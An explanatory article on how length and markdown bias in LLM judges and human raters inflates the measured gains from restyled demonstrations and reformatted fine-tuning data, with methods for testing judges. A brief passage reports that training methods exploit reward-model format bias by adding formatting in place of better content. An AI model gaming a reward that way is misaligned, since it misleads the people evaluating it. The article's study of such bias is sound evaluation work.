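# Length and markdown bias in judging restyled demonstrations and reformatted training data

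## How restyling gains are scored, and where length and formatting enter

People and programs that rate language models' answers can have length bias and format bias. A rater with length bias prefers the longer of two answers by more than the added content justifies. A rater with format bias prefers lists, headings or bold text even when the content is the same. (Chat systems mostly write this formatting in markdown, plain-text marks that are displayed as headings and bullets.) Both biases matter to research on a cheap way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, which is to rewrite the example answers it imitates so that they read like a polished chatbot's. This rewriting usually raises the model's scores, but it also usually makes the model's answers longer and more heavily formatted, so the scores alone do not show how much of the rise comes from better content.

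### Base models, demonstrations and fine-tuning data

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a model usually fails when given a question: it repeats the question, invents further questions, adds background to the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. One remedy, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, is to put demonstrations in the prompt. A demonstration is an example question with its answer. Because the model continues whatever text it gets, it tends to answer the next question in the same way. The other remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on a large set of questions and answers.

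Lin and colleagues also gave a reason to think that much of what a base model lacks is form. They took answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7b and checked which token (a word or piece of a word) the base version would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and its top three choices included that token at 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" or the "1" that opens a numbered list. These percentages probably overstate what the base model can do alone, since at every position it was continuing text the chat model had already written. But the same effect makes demonstrations appealing, because if a few opening words determine the form of an answer, a few well-formed examples might supply those words.

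Restyling changes the length, structure or tone of the answer in a demonstration and leaves the question unchanged. In URIAL, the method of Lin and colleagues, the model answers ordinary questions after seeing demonstrations that open with a friendly restatement of the question, go through numbered points with a topic and details for each, and close with a short summary. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite the answers and compares several styles: a three-part structure, a human tone, a "lengthy" style that adds detail, all of these combined, and a refusal style for unsafe requests. Some restyling therefore deliberately lengthens the answers. URIAL also puts a system prompt before the demonstrations, a general instruction asking for answers that are "well-structured and provide detailed information", so comparing URIAL with plain demonstrations changes both the style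 of the demonstrations and the system prompt.

An invented example gives the flavour. Suppose the question in the demonstration is how often to water a snake plant, and the plain answer reads:

> Every two to three weeks, and less often in winter.

A restyled answer might read:

> Snake plants are forgiving, so this is an easy one to get right!
>
> 1. Spring to autumn: Water every two to three weeks, once the soil has dried out.
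> 2. Winter: Water less often, about once a month.
>
> Keep an eye on the soil and your plant should do well.

Restyling lengthened the answer from ten words to forty-eight. Some of the added words give advice that the plain answer lacked (wait for dry soil, once a month in winter), but most only change the style. Rewriting an answer's style usually changes its content a little too.

Reformatting applies the same idea to fine-tuning data. In *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), the researchers wrote a preferred layout for each of 46 kinds of task. A classifier sorts the questions by kind, and a language model rewrites each existing answer to fit the layout. A maths puzzle, for instance, gets an analysis, a list of steps, an explanation, the result and a conclusion. Stories and poems keep their original form. For five tasks that depend on outside knowledge, the pipeline also feeds search results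 into the rewrite, so the facts can change along with the layout. If the new answer is less than half as long as the old one, the pipeline keeps the old one. This rule was meant to catch failed rewrites, but the published filters contain no matching rule for answers that have grown.

### From answers to a score

The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that evaluates answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to use an LLM judge. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Grading requires fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift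 when the judge model changes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to justify using LLM judges, but it cannot rule out a bias that people and the judge share, because a shared preference for long lists would count as agreement.

Pairwise results usually appear as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Where the judge returns a probability and not a plain verdict, the win rate is the average of those probabilities:

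$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_m$ the model's answer, $z_b$ the reference answer from a baseline model $b$, and $f$ the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. A model level with the baseline scores 50. With single-answer grading, the gain from restyling is the difference between two average scores.

Five benchmarks supply most of the published figures:

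- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and in the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and reports a win rate.
- MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, which an LLM judge commonly marks from 1 to 10.
- just-eval-instruct, which came out with URIAL, has 1,000 instructions; GPT-4 marks 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT marks the other 200 for safety.
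- Arena-Hard takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users and has an LLM judge compare each answer with a fixed reference.
- Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets members of the public put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

Just-eval-instruct scores depth and engagement, which are close to the qualities that restyling deliberately adds to the demonstrations. A judge that gives a more detailed answer a higher depth score may be scoring as instructed.

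### Mediators and confounders

Restyling the demonstrations changes the answers the model writes. They may become more accurate or more relevant, and they certainly tend to become longer. With Llama-2-7b, Lin and colleagues report that answers averaged 87 words after plain demonstrations and 200 after URIAL's, while the average score rose from 3.18 to 4.33. If the rater responds to length, then length is a mediator, meaning that restyling affects the score partly by making answers longer.

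A confounder, by contrast, is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it produces an association between them that the treatment did not create. If a researcher restyled only the demonstrations on easy topics, topic would influence both which demonstrations were restyled and how well the model scored. Restyling the same demonstrations that serve as the plain comparison, or choosing at random which ones to restyle, addresses this problem. Neither step controls for answer length, because the restyling itself changes the length.

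There is good evidence for the second link, from length to score, but its size depends on the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question scored by the same judge, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the position in which it appeared. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 higher on the marking rubric. This is an association, and some of the difference may exist because the longer answers were better. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured expanded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns that this figure rests on one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. With judges like these, changes in length might explain very little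 of a restyling gain.

Much of the literature still calls length and formatting confounders. *MedArena* (2026), a study of clinicians' votes between medical answers, calls its adjustment for length, headers and similar features a "confounder analysis", although the competing models produce those features themselves. Dubois and colleagues call length a known "confounder" in their opening pages and an "undesirable mediator" once they draw the causal graph. "Confounder" is sometimes the right word. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and draws both answers in a pair from the same model, so that their average lengths are almost equal (562 tokens against 561). Had the answers come from two models, the stronger model might have been both more often correct and more long-winded, and length would have been correlated with correctness without being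 caused by it. Restyling, however, clearly causes the change in length. Calling length a "confounder" in that case wrongly suggests that removing its influence brings the estimate closer to the true effect of restyling, when the adjusted estimate measures a different effect.

### Total effect and effect at fixed style

Write $t=1$ for restyled demonstrations and $t=0$ for plain ones. Let $s$ stand for the length and formatting of the model's answer, $S(t)$ for the length and formatting the model falls into when left alone, and $Y(t,s)$ for the score. The total effect of restyling is

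$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1,S(1)) - Y(0,S(0))\right],$$

which is the difference between the two scores as an ordinary experiment records them. The effect at fixed style is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1,s) - Y(0,s)\right],$$

the difference that remains when both sets of answers have the same length and formatting $s$. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, and the length regression that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval aims at its counterpart for length alone.

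The two can be far apart. Take an invented experiment with marks out of ten, and imagine that the researcher could force the answers into either form:

| | 90 words, no lists | 200 words, with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Restyled demonstrations | 5.4 | 7.0 |

When length and formatting are not controlled, the model writes 90-word answers after plain demonstrations and 200-word answers with lists after restyled ones. The experiment shows only the scores for these two cases, 5.0 and 7.0, for a total effect of 2.0. At fixed style, the effect is 0.4 if both sets of answers are short and 0.8 if both are long, because restyling helps more when the model has room to use what it has picked up. Any claim about the surviving gain, meaning the part of an improvement that remains after a stated control, therefore has to include the length and formatting at which it holds.

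Some of the 1.2 points that come with longer, listed answers may be real improvement, so the 0.8 gain at fixed style can't be taken as the whole of it. Such answers raise the score from 5.0 to 6.2 even with plain demonstrations, and a reader with no preference for length or lists might grant most of that rise. If the extra 110 words contain steps that the short answers had no room for, and this reader would award 0.9 for them, then the bias is 0.3 and the deserved gain is 1.7 out of 2.0. Neither the total effect nor the effect at fixed style equals 1.7, so estimating the deserved gain requires some independent judgement of what the extra words are worth.

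There is good evidence that longer answers can contain more real content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. In their experiments, length affected the judge's preferences through information mass. They treat this influence as something to remove, but a user who wanted the information might not. *Judging the Judges* provides a clearer case, in which researchers truncated one of two answers so that the longer one was more complete. The judges correctly picked the longer answer 88% to 100% of the time.

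An experiment in the opposite direction shows how much a length control can take away. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a model towards short, plain answers, and the median answer fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also gave fewer of the risk warnings that Korean industry rules call for when a firm recommends an investment, by about 22 percentage points. Han then assigned answer lengths directly. At 400 characters and above the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points, and at 200 and below it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the total effect ran through length, then, and what it carried was warnings to investors. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had served these runs and reports the results as unverified on that point, so they are better as an illustration than as an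 estimate.)

Han assigned lengths rather than adjusting for them statistically, which is preferable where possible because answers that come out long on their own also differ from short ones in other ways. A hard question, for instance, may draw a longer answer and a lower mark, so an adjustment that ignores the question will misjudge the effect of length. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) addressed this by comparing answers to the same prompt. The researchers altered the internals of one of Google's Gemma models to see whether its answers became less empathetic, and this also changed the length of its answers. After they controlled for length and prompt, most of the drop in the LLM judge's marks for cognitive empathy disappeared. On a separate classifier that does not reward length, the drop barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.193. They caution that the adjustment cannot rule out other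 changes caused by the intervention. Similarly, controlling for word count in restyled answers does not remove any effect that headings, bold text or a friendly opening line have on the judge's marks.

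## Testing an LLM judge for length and markdown preference

Before an LLM judge scores restyled answers, researchers can check it for length and format bias by giving it pairs of answers with the same content in different forms and counting how often it picks each form. If the judge doesn't favor bullets, correcting its scores for a bullet preference could remove a real gain.

### Building the pairs

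One way to test for length bias is to have the judge compare a short answer with a padded version of it. The plain advice on the snake plant was "Every two to three weeks, and less often in winter." A padded version might read, "As a general rule, you should water it about once every two to three weeks, and when winter comes around you should water it less often than you do during the rest of the year." The padding adds no information, so a judge without length bias should declare a tie, or pick the short answer if it penalizes padding.

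A judge that ignores completeness could also pass this test, so researchers add pairs in which the longer answer is better, made by cutting off the end of a full answer. A judge that rates the padded pairs as ties and picks the full answer over the truncated one is responding to content. One that picks the longer answer both times is probably responding to length, at least in part. If a judge can't distinguish a full answer from a truncated one, its ties on the padded pairs are little evidence that it lacks a length bias.

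To test for format bias, the researcher writes the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The two versions match only approximately, because headings add words and a numbered list needs a few connectives when it becomes a paragraph.

Each pair should go to the judge twice, with the positions swapped, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Testing a judge on two identical answers is a poor substitute, because it can call them a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, no judge scored above 0.04 for position on identical answers. On pairs of real answers in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), seven of twelve judges favoured the first slot by between 0.13 and 0.48 on a scale from -1 to 1. One of the seven, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 0.19 and had also been tested on identical answers.

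### The signed bias score

Sadman Kabir Soumik, the independent researcher who wrote *Judging the Judges*, turns the verdicts into a signed bias score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers other})$$

The target is the longer answer in a length test and the markdown answer in a formatting test. The score runs from -1 to +1 and is zero if the judge always declares a tie or splits its choices evenly.

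Suppose a researcher has 50 markdown and prose pairs and shows each one in both orders (the counts are invented):

| | Markdown preferred | Prose preferred | Tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown shown first | 36 | 8 | 6 | +0.56 |
| Markdown shown second | 26 | 14 | 10 | +0.24 |
| Both orders | 62 | 22 | 16 | +0.40 |

The score is (62 - 22) / 100 = +0.40. If the researcher had run only the first order, the score would have been +0.56, partly because the judge prefers the first slot.

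If a tie counts as half a win, the target's win rate is $P(\text{prefers target}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+b)$ because the three probabilities add up to 1. A score of +0.40 therefore means that markdown has a 70% win rate against the plain-text version of the same content. A researcher could compare those 20 points above an even split with the gain attributed to restyling.

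The 100 verdicts are not independent, because each pair of answers is judged in both orders. If we cautiously treat the 50 pairs as the sample size, the 95% margin is about ±0.23, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from +0.17 to +0.63. The score also doesn't show how many verdicts were ties. A judge that picked markdown 40 times and declared 60 ties would also score +0.40, without ever picking the prose.

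### Five judges from 2025

Soumik used 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers. In the padding test, the base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. Another 25 pairs matched full answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut off after about 182 words. Five judges compared the answers in these pairs between April and June 2025, using a minimal prompt that allowed ties.

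| Judge | Markdown score | Length score | Share picking the full answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | -0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | -0.04 | 0.96 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, markdown would have an 88% win rate over the same content in prose, compared with 55% with GPT-4o. So if restyled demonstrations changed only the formatting of a model's answers, the scores might show a large improvement with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small one with GPT-4o.

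Preferences also varied by topic, which the averages don't show. On maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (-0.45) and slightly for coding (-0.15), but preferred markdown for the other three topics. These preferences largely cancel out, leaving an overall score of +0.10. Each topic score comes from only ten questions, so the exact values are imprecise, but a benchmark made up mostly of maths and coding will show a different preference from one made up mostly of creative writing.

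A strong preference for markdown isn't necessarily a bias, since readers may find a list easier to follow. Soumik checked this on 30 of the pairs with two annotators, including himself. The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Of the four models that chose markdown most often, Llama looks closest to the annotators, but only because it declared ties, which they never did. It chose prose in just 3% of cases. On the signed scale, the annotators score +0.14, GPT-4o +0.13 and Llama +0.70.

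This evidence suggests bias, but there isn't much of it. The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely better than chance, and the margin of error on their 57% is about 13 points either way. Soumik knew what he was testing, and markdown is easy to spot even when the order is random. He excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The annotators also saw the headings and bullets rendered, whereas a language model reads the hash signs and asterisks as text. Still, even if the true human rate were 70%, the two Gemini judges and Claude would be above it.

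The length scores are less well supported. Claude's -0.12 amounts to a net six verdicts out of 50, and GPT-4o's -0.04 to two. If Claude never declared a tie, its score would have a margin of error of about ±0.28, so the interval would easily include zero. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough to distinguish from chance even if those models never declared a tie.

The padded pairs also have a flaw. In 16 of the 50, the longer answer was in the wrong slot because, according to Soumik, the expansion sometimes came out shorter than the base answer. He kept these pairs and counted the longer answer as the target. If he is right about the cause, a judge that picked the longer answer in those pairs was picking the original, not the expansion. An earlier calculation scored by slot, regardless of length, which made all five judges appear to prefer concise answers. Some of the paper's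 text still describes that result, but the table gives the corrected values.

The whole dataset also comes from one author and one writing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is among the judges. The two Gemini models have the highest markdown scores. Perhaps they favor their own family's formatting and would favor another model's bullets less.

### When the plainer answer is the better one

Pairs with equal content show how form affects a judge when neither answer is better. In most real comparisons one answer is better, and a judge might then ignore the formatting. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether form can turn a judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. A language model rewrites both answers, removing the tested feature from the better answer and adding it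 to the worse one. In the formatting test, called "beauty", the worse answer gets the attractive layout.

Rewriting can damage the content, so Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers again, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human label. From 500 pairs for each test, 291 remained for length and 304 for formatting. They then calculated how many of a judge's correct verdicts went wrong:

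$$\text{Bias Sensitivity Rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before rewriting and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before rewriting}}$$

A judge that got 200 pairs right, and then got 50 of those wrong after the rewriting, would have a rate of 25%. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges. Here are six of them:

| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 |
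| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 |

Length and formatting can therefore outweigh content, and for some judges they often do. Fine-tuning a model for judging doesn't necessarily prevent this. Four judges in the study, including Auto-J, had been fine-tuned this way, and three of them lost more than half of their correct verdicts to length. A judge can also be much more vulnerable to one bias than the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about twice as vulnerable to formatting as to length, and o4-mini was the reverse, so each bias needs its own test.

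Accuracy on ordinary pairs is also a poor guide to length bias. Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models, which developers use to train other models and which give each answer a single score. Two of these had almost the same overall accuracy before the rewriting, 83.0% and 83.1%, but length overturned 15.5% of one model's correct verdicts and 38.2% of the other's.

The formatting rates may be too low because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge with the +0.76 markdown score, did the filtering. The filtering removed any pair that Gemini misjudged because of an attractive layout, so the examples most likely to mislead a judge may be missing. The rates also ignore verdicts that went from wrong to right, which may make them overstate the bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, which suggests that many of its flips were on close calls.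 GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, which is much harder to attribute to noise.

### Padding and the judges of 2026

All of these judges are at least a year old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests five judges released in 2026 and two from 2024. The paper mainly studies typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, but it runs the same tests on ordinary LLM judges.

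Lukassen and colleagues' padding test has 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to pad the answers with redundant sentences and no new information. CALM, the older benchmark that supplied the material, had padded only the worse answer. That detects a bias towards padding, but a judge biased against padding passes easily, because the padding pushes it towards the right verdict. So they padded the better answer as well.

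They also sent every original pair to each judge twice to measure how often the verdict changed by chance. They subtracted these chance changes from the changes after padding and called the difference the excess. The first two columns below give the excess per 100 verdicts. The last column shows the direction of the effect, as the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the better answer when that answer was padded.

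| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Change in picks for the padded better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | -4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | -19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | -18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | -12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | -11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | -10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored answers higher when they were padded, whether the padding was in the better or the worse answer. The five judges from 2026 scored padded answers lower, but a test that padded only the worse answers would have suggested that padding barely affects their scores. If restyling makes a model's answers longer mostly by padding them, judges like these would probably understate the improvement in content.

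It is less clear whether this is a bias. The prompt told the judges not to let length influence them, but it also asked them to consider helpfulness and relevance, and padding plausibly makes an answer less helpful. The two original answers differed mainly in clarity, so padding the clearer one with redundant sentences might make it the worse answer. The padding also sometimes changed the tone. One padded answer about the price of a pen gained asides like "boom, right there". Tone strongly affects these judges' verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues had answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the five newest judges changed between 29 and 38 verdicts per 100 beyond chance.

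Their tests do not vary markdown. The large markdown scores in *Judging the Judges* come from models that now have successors, which may respond to markdown differently. Because judges' treatment of padding has changed, there is good reason not to guess how the newer models treat markdown.

### Length in answers nobody has edited

A drawback of synthetic pairs is that no one writes answers like the ones in them. Mikhailov and colleagues compared LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of ordinary model answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator said which answer was better on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. Twelve LLM judges did the same, with each pair shown in both orders. The measure of length bias is how much more often a judge picks the longer answer than the annotators do.

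The annotators picked the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%, with ten of the twelve judges above the human rate. Using 50% as the baseline instead of the human rate would have overstated the judges' average bias threefold. On overall quality, judges and annotators picked the longer answer at nearly the same rate when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges picked it 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did. Restyling demonstrations can easily produce a length difference of that kind, as it did in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

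The excess was also larger for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4 points). It averaged 7.5 points in English but was slightly negative in Hindi, where the annotators themselves strongly favoured longer answers.

These pairs are closer to real use, but their length and content vary together, and Mikhailov and colleagues say that the figures do not isolate the effect of verbosity. A judge might pick the longer answer more often because it notices useful detail that the annotator skimmed. Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a review afterwards, so it is also unclear how often two annotators would have agreed.

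The published data show that a judge's measured preference for length depends on where the extra words came from, which makes it hard to summarise with a single number per judge. On Soumik's padded pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the longer one. On the pairs in *PRIMEAPE*, Claude exceeded the annotators' preference for length by 6.6 points and Gemini by only 2.8. Llama 3.3-70B showed a high preference for length on both. Claude may penalise filler but reward extra content more than the annotators did, which would fit its perfect score on the truncated pairs, or the padding test may have been too small to measure its preference accurately. The published data don't settle which explanation is right.

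### Why one judge's bias cannot be assumed of another

The direction of the length effect and the size of the markdown effect have both differed between judges. There are reasons to doubt that even related models behave alike, so testing one member of a family may not be enough.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour formats such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also reports that a reward model acquired a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased. Methods that use such a model then exploit the bias, because adding formatting is usually easier than improving the content. The paper points this out for both best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and repeated training of a language model on pairs of its own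 answers, ranked by the reward model. If so little data can bias a reward model, two judges with nearly identical training could plausibly have different format preferences.

The other results fit this. Three of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were built from Llama 3.1 8B, and the attractive layout overturned 20.4%, 35.2% and 46.8% of their correct verdicts. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance when the better answer was padded. Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, changed 2 more than expected by chance.

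The same model can give different results under different prompts. When Soumik asked GPT-4o and Claude to reason step by step before their verdicts, GPT-4o's length score went from -0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from -0.12 to +0.06. The samples were small, so the exact shifts are uncertain, but a test run with one prompt is weak evidence about a benchmark that uses another. Results may also not hold for later runs under the same model name, because providers can change which version the name points to. Soumik notes this problem for several of his judges, including GPT-4o.

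Adding a second judge as a check doesn't solve the problem. The five strongest judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with the annotators (0.46 against 0.28, where zero is chance agreement). If two judges both approve of a set of restyled answers, both may just prefer the style.

So the test has to use the judge, version and prompt that will score the restyled answers, on the same kinds of question. For a reader to be able to use the result, it should include:

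- how the researchers made the pairs, how long the answers were, and which model wrote them;
- separate results for length and formatting, with wins, losses and ties in each order;
- how often the judge changes its verdict when it sees the same pair again;
- what happens when the padding or the layout is on the better answer, and when it is on the worse one;
- the choices of several people on the same pairs, with ties allowed for both people and judge;
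- a margin of error that treats each pair, and not each verdict, as one observation.

Fifty pairs are enough to detect a score like Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76, but not to distinguish Claude's -0.12 from zero. Measuring a score near zero with a margin of ±0.10 takes about 385 pairs if the judge rarely declares ties, or 770 verdicts when each pair is judged in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts for their 2026 judges, so the test would cost less than $6 for answers of similar length, plus the time of the people who read the pairs.

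## What human raters reward, and when style is quality

Tests with matched pairs show how strongly a judge prefers length or markdown, but not whether to correct for that preference. If people want longer answers for good reasons, a judge that ignores length is a worse substitute for human raters. So the evaluator has to decide which preferences to remove. What people reward is a sensible place to start, though they make mistakes that a judge shouldn't copy.

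### What people reward

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. The raters may have missed the factual errors rather than preferred false answers, since anyone can see that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but noticing a false statement takes knowledge or a search. The ranking also depends on how serious the deliberate flaws were, since most readers would forgive one wrong date sooner than an answer that stops halfway.

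Wu and Aji also collected separate ratings for different qualities, including accuracy, instead of one overall verdict. This noticeably improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. One explanation is that the crowd workers had no means of checking facts, so they missed errors even when asked about accuracy.

People also reward detail, perhaps as much as LLM judges do. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions concisely, in detail, and under a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. Twenty-five tech professionals and researchers with expertise in language models compared these with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. The table gives the win rates against the ordinary answers.

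| GPT-4's answers | People (%) | GPT-4 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50.8 points with people and 49.9 points with the judge. The rises were 40.5 and 39.7 points when Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, and 36.3 and 29.5 points when Qwen 1.5 72B did. The judge did not respond more strongly to detail than people did in any of the three cases. This may not hold for other raters or pairs. People who work with language models may be used to long chatbot answers, and in *PRIMEAPE* most of the judges picked the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

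People might favor long replies less when they have to listen to them, since a longer reply takes more of their time. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied spoken dialogue. It kept 1,602 comparisons in which people listened to two replies and picked the better one, and it also ran comparisons with three LLM judges that accept audio. Its length bias measure is the signed bias score multiplied by 100.

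| Rater | Picked the longer reply (%) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5 | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1 | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6 | +17.3 |

Du and colleagues' data offer little support for their general claim that LLM judges overvalue long replies more than people do. The claim rests mainly on Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which picked the longer reply only 2.1 points more often than people did, a difference within the sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it less often than people did, and the three judges' average bias is 11.9, slightly below the human figure.

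The human +12.9 isn't a pure measure of bias either, because the replies also differed in content. Du and colleagues found that very short replies scored badly and that length beyond a minimum added little. Some of the preference may be a reasonable dislike of replies too short to answer the question.

There is much less evidence on formatting. Speech has no headings or bullets, and Hu and colleagues list formatting among the biases they did not examine. The 57% markdown rate in *Judging the Judges* came from two annotators. Readers may well like markdown, but these studies don't show how much.

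### Desirability and information mass

If people reward longer answers, it matters what they are rewarding in them. Hu and colleagues assume that desirability and information mass together make up the quality of an answer:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $z$ the answer and $e$ the rater. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the rater accepts the answer. This probability can depend on properties such as consistency and toxicity. Hu and colleagues measure information mass, $H$, by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer contains that the instruction does not already determine.

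They tested each part separately, with GPT-4 as the judge. To vary desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or padded with broad, unrelated details, while keeping the information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. Each kind won far less than 50% of its comparisons with the ordinary answers. Prompts for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate above 50%. In another test, they repeated the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so the judge wasn't rewarding length alone.

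The concise and detailed prompts varied information mass and set no explicit requirements for desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

The effect of length also has a limit. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to write within set word ranges and compared the results with its ordinary answers:

| Average length (words) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 47.3 |
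| 541 | 62.6 |
| 708 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 67.0 |

The longest answers had the highest measured information mass but a lower win rate than the 708-word answers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent.

These experiments are good evidence that desirability and information mass both matter, but they don't show that the two can be separated as cleanly as the formula suggests. A request for detail might also make an answer more desirable, because a concise answer can leave out a caveat the reader needs. Both would then change together, and the experiment could not show which one the judge had rewarded.

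Entropy is also a poor measure of how useful information is. A false detail can add as much entropy as a true one, and the answers full of unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary answers. Truth and relevance fall under desirability in this scheme. So if a restyled demonstration leads a model to write answers with more information mass, the extra information could be a missing step in a repair or irrelevant background about the tools.

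### When the more informative answer is wrong

A judge might prefer the more informative answer even when its information is false. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call this informativeness bias in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They studied how judges compare pairs of answers to questions about images, where annotators had already chosen the better answer. In one example, someone asks for the name of a park. The first answer correctly says the name isn't visible, and the second invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model, asked the question directly, replies that the image doesn't show a name.

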